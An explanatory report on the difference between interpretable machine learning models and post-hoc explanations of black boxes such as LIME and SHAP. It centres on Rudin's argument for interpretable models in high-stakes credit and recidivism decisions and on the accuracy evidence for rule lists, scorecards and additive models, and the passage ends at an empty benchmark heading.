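# Interpretable models and explained black boxes: what the terms mean, and why explanations are mistaken for causal claims

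## What "interpretable" and "explainable" mean

A machine learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn a set of features (input variables such as age, salary or number of late payments) into a prediction. The prediction might be the chance that a borrower will default, or the name of the bird in a photograph. Some models are short enough to read. Others combine thousands or millions of learned numbers in ways nobody can follow. To find out why one of these models gave a particular answer, people usually run a second program that produces an explanation after the model has been trained. Researchers often call the readable models *interpretable* and the unreadable ones that come with an explanation *explainable*, but they have never agreed on how to use these terms.

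Lenders often encounter this difference because some must give reasons for their decisions, and models now do much of the scoring. In India, the Reserve Bank's Fair Practices Code requires a lender that rejects an application to state the main reasons in writing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). By November 2024, about 54 percent of European banks used AI to assess credit, according to a European Banking Authority figure cited in *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025).

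Take one applicant, who paid late a few months ago and has late payments on a large share of past accounts. The first lender uses a short list of rules, adapted here from an example by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The lender refuses the loan if any one of these holds:

- the credit history is too short, and at least one past account went bad;
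- at least four past accounts went bad;
- there is a recent late payment, and a high share of the accounts have late payments.

The last rule fits the applicant, so the answer is no. Anyone with the list can check this in a few seconds, and can also see that a higher salary would have made no difference, because no rule uses salary. Rudin adds that even if the list had hundreds of rules, the applicant would need to see only the one that applied.

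Now suppose a second lender scores the same file with several hundred decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and adds up their outputs. The total puts the risk of default at 55 percent, and the lender refuses. Nobody can tell from the trees why the figure is 55. So the lender runs a separate tool, which starts from the average applicant's 20 percent and prints a small table: recent late payment, plus 18 points; share of accounts with late payments, plus 12; debt, plus 9; long credit history, minus 4. (The numbers are invented, but the format is a common one.)

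The applicant gets a reason in both cases, and the two reasons look similar. But the rule determines the decision, whereas the table is another program's description of it, and someone still has to check whether that description is accurate.

Rule lists this short exist outside textbooks. In *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) describe one that their team at IBM Research entered in a contest run by FICO, the company behind the main US credit score. It uses two rules with three conditions each to predict whether someone will repay a home equity line of credit. It was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 74 percent for the best model of any kind.

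### Rudin's distinction

Rudin says there cannot be a single definition of an interpretable model, because what counts as readable depends on the domain. Such models usually have a constraint on their form. The constraint may keep the model small, or it may make the model respect something people already know about the subject, for example that predicted risk can only go up as missed payments go up, or that each feature adds a separate amount to the total.

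For data in tables, a small number of features is often a sensible criterion for interpretability, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. This criterion doesn't work for photographs, because people don't read a picture pixel by pixel. Rudin's example for photographs is a neural network that compares parts of a new bird photograph, such as the head or the throat, with typical parts it picked out during training, then adds up the similarities to name the species. Rudin counts this network as interpretable because it actually computes its answer from those comparisons.

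Interpretability is therefore a matter of degree. Rudin's spectrum runs from models in which a person can see how all the variables act together to otherwise opaque models with one mild constraint, such as the rule about missed payments. So two researchers who disagree about how well interpretable models perform may be thinking of different models.

*Black box* also covers two situations. A model may be too complicated for anyone to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or its owner may keep it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to score the chance that a defendant will be arrested again, is Rudin's example of a model that is secret but not very complex. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. Outsiders can see which features a complicated but open model uses and can study its parts, but they may not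 even be able to run test cases on a secret one. Some models are both secret and complicated, and Rudin points out that keeping a model secret gives its owner a reason to make it complicated, since rivals could easily reconstruct a very simple formula from its outputs.

An explanation, in the sense Rudin thinks most common, is a separate model meant to reproduce most of what the black box does. Lundberg and Lee, who devised one of the most popular explanation methods, define it similarly in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), as any interpretable approximation of the original model. They say a simple model needs no such approximation because it is its own best explanation. Rudin opposes using these approximations for high-stakes decisions because they can misdescribe the original model, while Lundberg and Lee want to improve them. Under both definitions, an explanation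 can differ from the model it explains. *Faithfulness* is the usual name for how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

Rudin's definition is a little too narrow to cover all the methods. Some popular explanations don't reproduce the model's behaviour and only give the results of a few well-chosen queries. The broader term *post-hoc explanation* includes these, because it means any account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

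### Four common methods

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the black box's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, prioritising the copies nearest the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's medical example, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

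SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, takes the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for one case, and divides it among the features. A feature's share is the change in the expected prediction when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features' values could be revealed. The second lender's table has this form, and its entries add up to exactly the 35 points between 20 and 55. The calculation is based on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for splitting a team's winnings among the players. LIME and SHAP both produce *feature attributions*, explanations that give each feature a number for its share in one prediction.

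Saliency maps do something similar for images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranked an image's pixels by how strongly a small change in each would affect the network's score for a given label, such as "dog". The resulting map is brightest where the score is most sensitive.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant who earned £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that works, but several different changes may work, and a person who cannot raise their income might prefer to hear about another.

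In these basic forms, all four methods are *local*, meaning they explain one prediction at a time. A *global* explanation describes the model as a whole. A lender might need both. Arya and colleagues report that a large financial institution wanted four questions answered about each of its models. One was global: which features generally matter most. The others were local: which features drove a certain decision, what minimal change would have altered it, and whether similar inputs get the same decision. A regulator will care more about the global question, and a refused applicant about the local ones.

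A list of rules serves both purposes. With a black box, people often build the global picture by averaging local attributions over many cases. This requires some care because, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn, a feature can matter a great deal near one input but hardly at all overall, or the reverse.

### Rival usages

Researchers use the terms inconsistently, although Rudin's distinction may still organise their ideas. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it the distinction that organises the field. Arya and colleagues, however, say in a footnote that they use "explainable" and "interpretable" fairly interchangeably, and cite Rudin as someone who doesn't. A survey, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), found that "understandability" and "transparency" are also used as synonyms.

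Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who build or study language software. Seven said "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable. When asked for definitions, however, ten tied explainability to accounting for a model's output regardless of its inner workings, and ten tied interpretability to understanding those workings. This is close to Rudin's distinction. Fifteen interviews are too few to represent the profession, but the academics, a little surprisingly, varied more in their terms than the practitioners did.

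Some of the confusion arises because "interpretable" covers several properties, and a model can have some without others. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) made this case before Rudin wrote. It separates transparency (how a model works) from post-hoc explanation (what else one can learn from the model), and divides transparency into three kinds.

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model in a reasonable time. The FICO contest tested something close to this. According to Arya and colleagues, the judges gave data scientists the explanations without the predictions, asked them to guess the model's output, and based 70 percent of each entry's score on accuracy and 30 percent on speed. *Decomposability* means that every part of the model, including each input and weight, has a meaning someone can state. *Algorithmic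 transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model (a weighted sum of the features), one can prove that training will settle on a single answer, but nobody could prove this for deep networks when Lipton wrote.

No family of models is inherently interpretable. Lipton observes that a very long rule list or a very deep decision tree can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. A part of a model can also mislead even when its meaning seems plain. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined and sorts its models by Lipton's three properties.

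*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) draws the distinction differently, using "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for relating that structure to what the science already knows. On this account, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable with the right gravitational constant or a wildly wrong one, because its form is just as easy to read. Whether the constant fits established knowledge is a matter of explainability.

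This usage conflicts with Rudin's. Gambhir and colleagues hold that in general nothing can be explainable without being at least partly interpretable, whereas in Rudin's terms an uninterpretable model with an explanation attached is the typical product of the field. Gambhir and colleagues also treat *mechanistic interpretability*, the effort to work out what the internal parts of a trained neural network do, as a major part of interpretability. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) follows the more usual classification and lists it among the global post-hoc explanations.

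Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework from October, sorts earlier authors into three camps: some think an interpretable model is explainable by default, some think the reverse, and some make no distinction. Zhong then separates five capacities. In the case of the refused loan they come to something like this:

- whether anyone can say what the entries in the credit file mean (interpretability of the data);
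- whether an observer can understand the relevant workings of the scoring model (interpretability of the model);
- whether the lender can put together an account of the refusal for the person asking (explainability of the result);
- whether an extra tool can extract information from the trained model (post-hoc interpretability);
- whether the applicant can understand the letter (interpretability of the explanation).

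The last item is easy to forget. A perfectly readable rule list can still produce a letter that the applicant doesn't understand.

"Explanation" can also refer to something that doesn't describe the model at all. In *TED*, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018) proposed training a system on past decisions together with the reasons a human expert gave for them, such as "insufficient salary" for a refused loan. The system learns to output both a decision and a reason. If it learns well, the reason will be the one a loan officer would have given. That could be useful to an applicant, but it doesn't show how the program arrived at the refusal.

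The rest of this report uses Rudin's definitions, made more precise. An *interpretable model* is constrained in form so that a person can follow how it computes its output by inspecting it. A *black box* is a model that nobody can follow, because it is too complex or is kept secret. It is still a black box if it has a post-hoc explanation, even an excellent one.

### Three questions behind one "why"

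The applicant may take the nine points for debt in the second lender's table as the answer to any of three questions.

*What does the model compute?* The answer describes which features the model uses and how it combines them. An interpretable model shows this completely, and a post-hoc explanation shows it to the extent that the explanation is faithful. Wachter and colleagues claim no more than this for counterfactuals, which they say require no knowledge of how causes work in the world. They compare a model's output to a person's belief. If a woman trusts a stranger more because he is a Capricorn, then "if he were not a Capricorn, she would trust him less" is a true and informative statement about her, but it gives us no information about Capricorns.

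*How do the model's predictions vary with the features?* This question is about a pattern across many cases, and predictions can vary strongly with a feature the model never uses. Suppose the lender's model never receives the applicant's age. Older people tend to have longer credit histories, so predicted risk will probably still fall with age. A simple second model fitted to the predictions, with age as an input, might match them rather well. It would then be a fair summary of the predictions, but it would misdescribe how the lender's model made them. Rudin suggests calling such things "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than "explanations".

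*What causes the outcome in the world?* This question is about borrowers and whether they repay. The *causal effect* of debt on default is how the chance of default would change if someone set the debt to a different level. A model can predict default well without getting this effect right, because any feature that correlates with default can improve its predictions. That includes features that share a *confounder* with default, meaning a common cause of both. For example, losing a job can increase a person's debt and also make them miss payments.

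In an example from Lipton, a borrower can improve their credit score without becoming any more able to repay. The borrower periodically asks the bank for a higher credit limit and keeps spending as before. This lowers the ratio of debt to limit, so the score rises, as a correct explanation of the model would predict.

Reading an interpretable model directly doesn't reveal what causes the outcome either. Rudin says that the explanations at issue concern how a model works, not how the world works. Rudin then extends the point to the interpretable models the paper recommends, saying that a variable's importance in a purely predictive model does not reflect a causal relationship with the outcome. The first lender's three rules show exactly how that lender decides, but not what makes people default.

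Readers don't mistake an explanation for a causal claim when the causal claim would be absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94 percent accuracy on messages held back from training. The explanation showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism group. This was valuable information about the program, and no reader would conclude that the word "Posting" makes people atheists. But debt sounds like a cause of default, and quite possibly is one, so a reader of the second lender's table could easily make the mistake.

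The field's own language makes this mistake easier. *Clarifying Model Transparency* (2025) defines interpretability partly as a grasp of the "causal relationships" that govern a model's decision-making. The phrase is defensible, since changing an input does change the output. But saying that a lower debt figure improves the score is a causal claim about a computer program. It doesn't show that lowering a borrower's debt makes them more likely to repay, and the table would list "plus 9" for debt either way.

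## The argument against explaining black boxes

If a wrong decision can cost someone a loan or their liberty, a wrong reason for it also does harm, and post-hoc explanations sometimes give wrong reasons. That worry is behind Rudin's case against them, which runs roughly like this:

1. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. So any explanation that people still need alongside a black box is wrong for some inputs.
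2. If the explanation agrees with the black box on 90 percent of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10 percent, and the user cannot tell which ones those are.
3. Even where the outputs agree, the explanation may use different features from the black box.
4. Even a correct explanation may leave out so much that the reader learns almost nothing.
5. For most high-stakes decisions, someone could build an interpretable model that predicts about as well.

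Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models and stop explaining black boxes. This conclusion depends on the claim about accuracy, because a hospital whose only accurate model is a black box might still be better off with a flawed explanation than with none.

### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Suppose the second lender fits a *surrogate*, a simple, readable model meant to copy its several hundred trees. If the surrogate gave the same answer as the trees for every possible applicant, the lender could delete the trees. The lender keeps them, so presumably the surrogate's answers differ from the trees' for some applicants.

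This reasoning is sound for surrogates of complicated models, but it doesn't cover a simple model that a company keeps secret. The model's formula would be a perfect explanation, and the company would still have a commercial reason not to release the formula.

It also doesn't cover explanations that never try to describe the whole model. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a refused applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The lender can check this by running the model again with £45,000. If the model approves, the statement is entirely true, although nobody could use it in place of the model. The London Tube map is similar. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses it as an example of deliberate distortion, since the real tunnels rarely run in straight lines. But passengers can still rely on the map to find out where to change trains. Zerilli goes further in *Explaining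 Machine Learning Decisions*, arguing that the field has been broadly right to put interpretability ahead of completeness and even realism.

But a true partial account may not be much use. Rudin imagines an applicant who could reverse a loan refusal either by cutting debt by $5,000 and raising savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 a week more. The lender doesn't know which is easier for the applicant, and the applicant may not know either until they try.

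### What 90 percent agreement means

Rudin's 90 percent figure is an illustration. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method only approached 85 percent agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse.

Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, nobody can trust the explanations, and so nobody can trust the black box. Both inferences need some qualification.

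The lender can compare the two outputs for the current applicant. If the trees refuse and the surrogate approves, the lender knows not to use that explanation. But it can't see errors in similar cases that nobody has run, or in cases where the two outputs agree for different reasons. A 90 percent agreement rate may therefore overstate how good the explanation is. SHAP is the extreme case because its entries always add up to the model's exact output. Perfect agreement on the case at hand is therefore no evidence that SHAP has divided the total among the features in a useful way.

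The step from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box is weaker. Lipton observes that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it without any interpretation. A lender, for example, can check its model by counting how many approved borrowers default. A bad explanation neither strengthens nor weakens that evidence. But the evidence no longer applies when conditions differ from those in the training data, and then it helps to know what the model relies on.

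### The right output from the wrong features

A summary that uses age can fit the predictions of a lender's model that never receives age. Rudin gives a similar example about race. Models that predict whether someone will be arrested after release usually use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in all the data Rudin discusses, a surrogate could copy the predictions fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." A defendant who read this would wrongly believe that the model used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS.

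This example is the main reason Rudin proposes speaking of "trends" instead of explanations. The rule about race is correct as a trend, and it may be what matters most to a regulator who is concerned with how often the model flags people from each group.

The objection is decisive against surrogates that can use features the model never saw, but it has less force against methods that only vary the black box's own inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, analyse a widely used version of SHAP that keeps some of an applicant's values, fills in the rest from other people, and records the average output. If the model ignores a feature, swapping its value never changes the output, so the feature's share is exactly zero. This version of SHAP could not give race a share in the arrest example. The new name therefore suits surrogates better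 than it suits this version of SHAP.

### Explanations too thin to use

Rudin presents two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog. One is supposed to show why the network might label it "Siberian husky", and the other why it might choose "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, because saliency maps tend to pick out edges whatever the label. They show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

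Researchers who demonstrate these methods often show only the map for the correct label, which Rudin calls misleading. A reader who sees a highlighted dog will probably conclude that the network recognises dogs, but a network that was always wrong could produce the same map.

Knowing which parts of an image a model relies on is sometimes enough to expose a fault, though. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, recalls a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it was relying on snow, which happened to appear with wolves in the training photographs. People could see that it would fail on other pictures without working out what the network did with the snow. Rudin describes a similar fault in a medical network that relied on the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition.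 Rudin concedes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this. A thin explanation can show that a model is relying on the wrong thing, even though, as the flute map illustrates, it can't show that the model is working properly.

### False but useful models

Fleisher accepts that post-hoc explanations compute something different from the black box and sometimes disagree with it, but rejects the inference that they probably can't provide much understanding. Scientists learn a great deal from *idealisations*, which are models that are deliberately inaccurate about their subject.

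The standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules never interacted. They do, but this hardly affects the result at low pressure and high temperature. A more extreme example is a model of vampire bats, which feed neighbours that failed to find a meal. Biologists use the model to explain how this habit could have evolved. It assumes that the bats meet in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. All three assumptions are false, but they make it easier to see that returning favours benefits a bat in the long run.

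Fleisher thinks LIME does the same job for a black box. It replaces a very complicated function with a short sum that people can follow. It sets the weight of minor features to zero, which indicates that the reader should ignore them. It also focuses on small changes to the input, which are often the ones an applicant could make.

The analogy shows that a false explanation isn't necessarily useless. But physicists know when they can use the gas law. As Sullivan explains, they can add correction terms for the interactions between molecules and see those terms become vanishingly small. Someone reading a LIME explanation usually has no similar way to check when they can rely on it.

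Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. Sullivan borrows a theory of idealisation from the philosophy of science, which holds that a model may distort only things that make no difference to what it is meant to explain. The nitrogen model distorted what people were arguing about, as does the surrogate that uses race.

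Sullivan finds that leading feature attribution and counterfactual methods often fail this standard, though better ones might meet it. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP may rank different features as most important for the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare for now. The two philosophers are closer than they first appear, since both deny that Rudin's argument proves post-hoc explanation can never work, and neither gives a lender much reason to rely on today's tools.

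### What a reader must already know about the model

Günther and colleagues make the missing check mathematically precise by asking what a reader learns about the model's other predictions from the explanation of one prediction.

Suppose a reader has a set of models they consider possible. Seeing the prediction for one applicant rules out the models that would give a different prediction, and seeing the explanation rules out those that would produce a different explanation. Some other applicants are then picked at random. The explanation is *informative* if there is some chance that it rules out at least one pattern of predictions for those applicants that was possible before the reader saw it. Otherwise, the reader has learned nothing from the explanation about how the model treats anyone else.

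If the model could be arbitrarily complicated, several popular explanations fail this test. One is the gradient, which measures how steeply the output rises or falls with each feature at the applicant's position. LIME computes something similar. Any smooth model can be changed in a tiny region around the applicant to have the reported slope there, without changing its predictions for any finite list of other applicants. The slope alone therefore doesn't rule out any predictions for those applicants. It becomes informative if the reader knows that the model's slopes are limited in size and change only gradually, because the slope at one point then constrains the predictions nearby.

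SHAP draws on more of the model, but it also fails if the model is a decision tree that could be of any depth. It fails even in its ideal case, where each feature adds a separate amount to the total and SHAP recovers each contribution exactly. The "plus 9" for debt in the second lender's table could be correct for this applicant while the model gives plus 30 to someone who owes £1 more. SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth.

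Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation is uninformative in this way, so is any finite number of them. This affects the common practice of averaging SHAP values over many cases to get a picture of the whole model.

Two kinds of explanation pass the test however complicated the model is, because they cover a whole region of inputs:

- a counterfactual that is certain to be the *nearest* input with a different outcome, since everyone closer to the applicant must then get the applicant's outcome;
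- an *anchor*, meaning a rule such as "income under £20,000 and more than two late payments", provided that everyone who fits the rule gets the same outcome.

These accounts are partial but accurate about what they cover, and they are hard to obtain. Programs that search for counterfactuals usually find a fairly close one without proving that it is the closest. An anchor that holds for 99 percent of the people it covers is again uninformative unless the reader knows the model is simple.

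The standard is strict in that it counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. A reader might assume that a lender's model doesn't change its output sharply between similar applicants, and would often be right. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on high probability for later work, and their theorems cover only tabular data.

In another respect, the standard is lax. Suppose the second lender's model has 300 trees, each six questions deep. Together they are equivalent to a single tree at most 1,800 questions deep, and because that depth is limited, SHAP counts as informative. But the proof relies on a sample of more than 2 to the power of 1,800 applicants, a number with over 500 digits. An explanation can therefore be informative in this sense and still tell a reader almost nothing. Günther and colleagues say they have not measured how much information an explanation carries.

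### Which purposes the argument affects

Günther and colleagues still recommend local explanations as rough guides for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional unjustified conclusion may do little damage. An engineer who suspects that a network is relying on snow can paint the snow out of the image and run the network again. Rudin's objections don't matter much for this work, because the explanation is only a lead that the engineer can test.

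A refused applicant can't rerun the lender's model. Even Fleisher, who defends post-hoc methods, insists that if the lender says the applicant's income was too low, low income must be what drove the decision. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, extends this thought to appeals, arguing that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, made by a different system using different logic. The objections about wrong explanations and wrong features therefore still hold when explanations are meant to give people reasons and let them contest decisions. A lender could partly meet these objections by giving only statements it has checked on the model itself, such as the £45,000 counterfactual.

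### Whether readability is the right goal

These arguments favour an interpretable model only if people can read it, and a linear model with hundreds of features is as hard to read as a very long rule list. Lipton adds that, to match a deep network, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features, which are built by combining and transforming the raw data, so a reader may not know what each weight refers to. A deep network, by contrast, tends to start from inputs that people recognise.

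Rudin could consistently answer that such a model isn't interpretable. But fewer models would then count as interpretable, which makes it harder to defend the claim that one of them will predict as well as a black box.

Leonelli raises a newer difficulty. Rudin wrote when an organisation could still choose between a black box and something simpler, but public agencies, courts and hospitals are now adopting large language models, and "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." This is true of reading letters and writing replies, but less clearly true of the decision itself. In Leonelli's own design for assessing benefit claims, the language model only extracts facts such as income and residency from documents. A Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on the others, then does the reasoning. This design uses a readable model where Rudin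 would want one, although Leonelli admits that translating reliably between ordinary language and the network's variables is an unsolved problem.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether interpretability should be the goal. People usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and Krishnan thinks that treating a lack of interpretability as the problem leads people to overlook other solutions. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination can compare refusal rates between groups without examining how the model works. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, reports the related point that tracing a signal's path through a neural network doesn't justify the network's output, just as describing someone's neurons wouldn't justify their answer to a question.

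The same is true of a rule list. The first lender's rules show exactly why the applicant was refused, but not whether it is fair to refuse people on those grounds. Still, a person can hardly argue about a rule without knowing what it is, and according to Pedeferri, Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept.

### Two policy proposals

According to Rudin, European data protection law calls for an explanation of certain automated decisions but leaves unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful. Rudin suggests two rules that would regulate the choice of model instead.

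The stronger proposal would forbid organisations to use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. Companies can't easily charge for each use of a formula that anyone can copy, so Rudin suggests paying the developers of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public. The rule might end the sale of models that predict reoffending, and possibly of some credit scores. Rudin accepts that if governments applied it too broadly, companies might withdraw from areas where machine learning could do some good.

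The weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would at least have to try those methods.

Neither rule requires anyone to show that a particular explanation is false. Both depend on a fair comparison of accuracy, and a company that hopes to sell a black box has little incentive to build a strong model to compare it with. Rudin complains that researchers already tune rival methods less carefully than their own, but hopes that the risk of public criticism would keep companies careful.

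The stronger rule would also require regulators to decide what "the same level" means. In the FICO contest, IBM's two-rule model scored about two percentage points below the best model of any kind, and an official would have to decide whether that gap is large enough to justify a black box. The weaker rule would require the lender to publish both figures and let its customers and critics judge.

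## Do interpretable models predict as well?

Both of Rudin's proposed rules depend on how accurate interpretable models can be. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, and says interpretable models and black boxes often don't differ significantly in accuracy on tabular data with meaningful features, like age or the number of late payments. Rudin grants that deep networks brought major gains on images and that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but had not come across such a task.

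The usual chart of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is weaker evidence than it looks. Rudin points out that its axes have no units and that it isn't based on data. DARPA, the US military's research agency, published the chart in 2016, and it shows the most accurate kinds of model as the hardest to explain.

### Trading errors against rules

Good short rule lists are hard to find. Older methods add one condition at a time, always taking the one that helps most at that moment, and then prune some away. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. The alternative is to define exactly what a good short model is and then search for the best one. Sparse models, meaning models with few parts, minimise this quantity:

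training error + λ × size of the model

Training error is the share of past cases the model gets wrong. The size of a rule list is the number of rules in it. The modeller chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and a list of three rules gets 34 percent of the training cases wrong. Its total is 0.34 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.37. A fourth rule that lowers the error to 33.4 percent raises the total to 0.334 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.374, so the best list leaves it out. If the fourth rule lowers the error to 32.5 percent, the total falls to 0.365 and the rule is included. A further rule must therefore remove at least one percentage point of error, which means that for every 1,000 training cases it must correct at least ten more errors than it introduces.

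CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, is a program that finds the rule list with the lowest total and proves that no other list does better. Trying every list could take until the end of the universe, in Rudin's estimate, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out huge numbers of lists at once. It took less than a minute on records from Broward County, Florida, and produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

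- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared lists like this one with COMPAS, the secret commercial score, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. With λ at 0.005, the lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average over ten splits of the data, and COMPAS 66.0 percent. Both figures varied by almost two points from split to split, so the half-point gap doesn't show that the lists were more accurate.

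COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, compared with three for the list. Rudin adds that if people filling in the COMPAS survey get 1 percent of the entries wrong, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one mistake. Testing accuracy on clean data doesn't show how such mistakes affect predictions.

Courts that buy COMPAS therefore seem to get no extra accuracy from using a secret model. But its tie with the rule list is weak evidence on whether complexity improves accuracy. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it is secret rather than very complex, so a rule list that matches it has not necessarily matched the best available black box. Rudin relies on other studies for that comparison. They found that standard and interpretable machine learning methods predict rearrest about equally well, for many types of crime and several definitions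 of reoffending.

### Points and curves

A *scoring system*, another very readable kind of model, gives each feature a whole number of points, and the total indicates the risk. Doctors use hundreds of them. The idea goes back at least to 1928, when the criminologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners partly on whether they were a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Anyone who reads that model can see that it is unfair and why.

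People have usually made scorecards by hand. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, learns them from data. It assigns each feature a whole number of points from −10 to 10, minimising a measure of prediction error plus a penalty of λ for each feature with nonzero points. The error measure penalises confident wrong predictions more than less confident ones. Even with ten features, there are 21 to the power of 10 possible scorecards, or about 17 trillion. Rudin says that fitting an ordinary linear model and rounding its weights, a simpler method, tends to give inaccurate models. RiskSLIM can find the best scorecard, or nearly the best, within a few minutes if the number of features is moderate. One scorecard it produced predicts arrest within three years from five items, each worth plus or minus one point.

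Points are crude, however. Risk may rise steeply between no late payments and two, then hardly at all between six and eight. An *additive model* handles this by giving each feature a curve:

risk score = baseline + f(late payments) + f(debt) + f(age) + …

Each *f* is a different curve that someone can plot and read. The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) describe how it learns in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*. The program fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature, and adds the result to that feature's curve. It then does the same for the next feature, and goes through the whole set many times. It can also add terms for pairs of features, such as debt and income.

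If the second lender used an EBM, it could still send the refused applicant a table listing the points for late payments and for debt, but the table would now show the model's actual arithmetic. The model would still be harder to understand than three rules, because a model with 50 features has 50 curves, which is too many to keep in mind at once.

A team that included Rudin won a prize with an additive model in the FICO contest on credit data, where IBM entered its two-rule model. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the contest's dataset.

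Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce a comparison from the documentation of the EBM software. The comparison uses AUC, which in a credit setting is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5. The EBM scored 0.928 at predicting who earns over $50,000, and XGBoost, a popular program for building sums of decision trees like the second lender's, scored 0.927. Both scored 0.981 on card fraud. On heart disease the EBM scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851, although Liyanage and Thayasivam got only 0.887 when they trained the EBM themselves. This is weak evidence, because it covers only three datasets and comes from the product's own documentation.

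### Why a simple accurate model might exist

Rudin uses the *Rashomon set* to explain how three rules could do as well as 130 factors, without assuming that the world is simple. The set is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a given dataset, it contains every model whose accuracy is within some chosen margin of the best model's.

Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers, and their predictions differ for 100 of them. Even if the models are equally good, one will often predict ten more borrowers correctly by chance. So the data can't reliably distinguish models whose accuracy differs by about one percentage point, and a great many models may be that close to the best.

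Rudin then argues that if the set is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably contains some functions that a simpler function could approximate well. The simpler function would be nearly as accurate, so it would be in the set too. Rudin credits a more formal version of the argument to work with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr. Quite different methods, such as neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees), often reach similar accuracy on the same data, which Rudin takes as a sign that large Rashomon sets are common.

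The argument makes it likely, but not certain, that a simple, accurate model exists, and Rudin presents the argument as a theory to test. It also doesn't provide a way to find the model, which can take a difficult search like the one CORELS carries out. Much also depends on the margin, since a large set of models within five points of the best may contain a short rule list when the set within half a point doesn't.

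If the theory is right, interpretable models should rarely fall far behind on tabular data, and benchmarks can check that.

### Results on recent benchmarks

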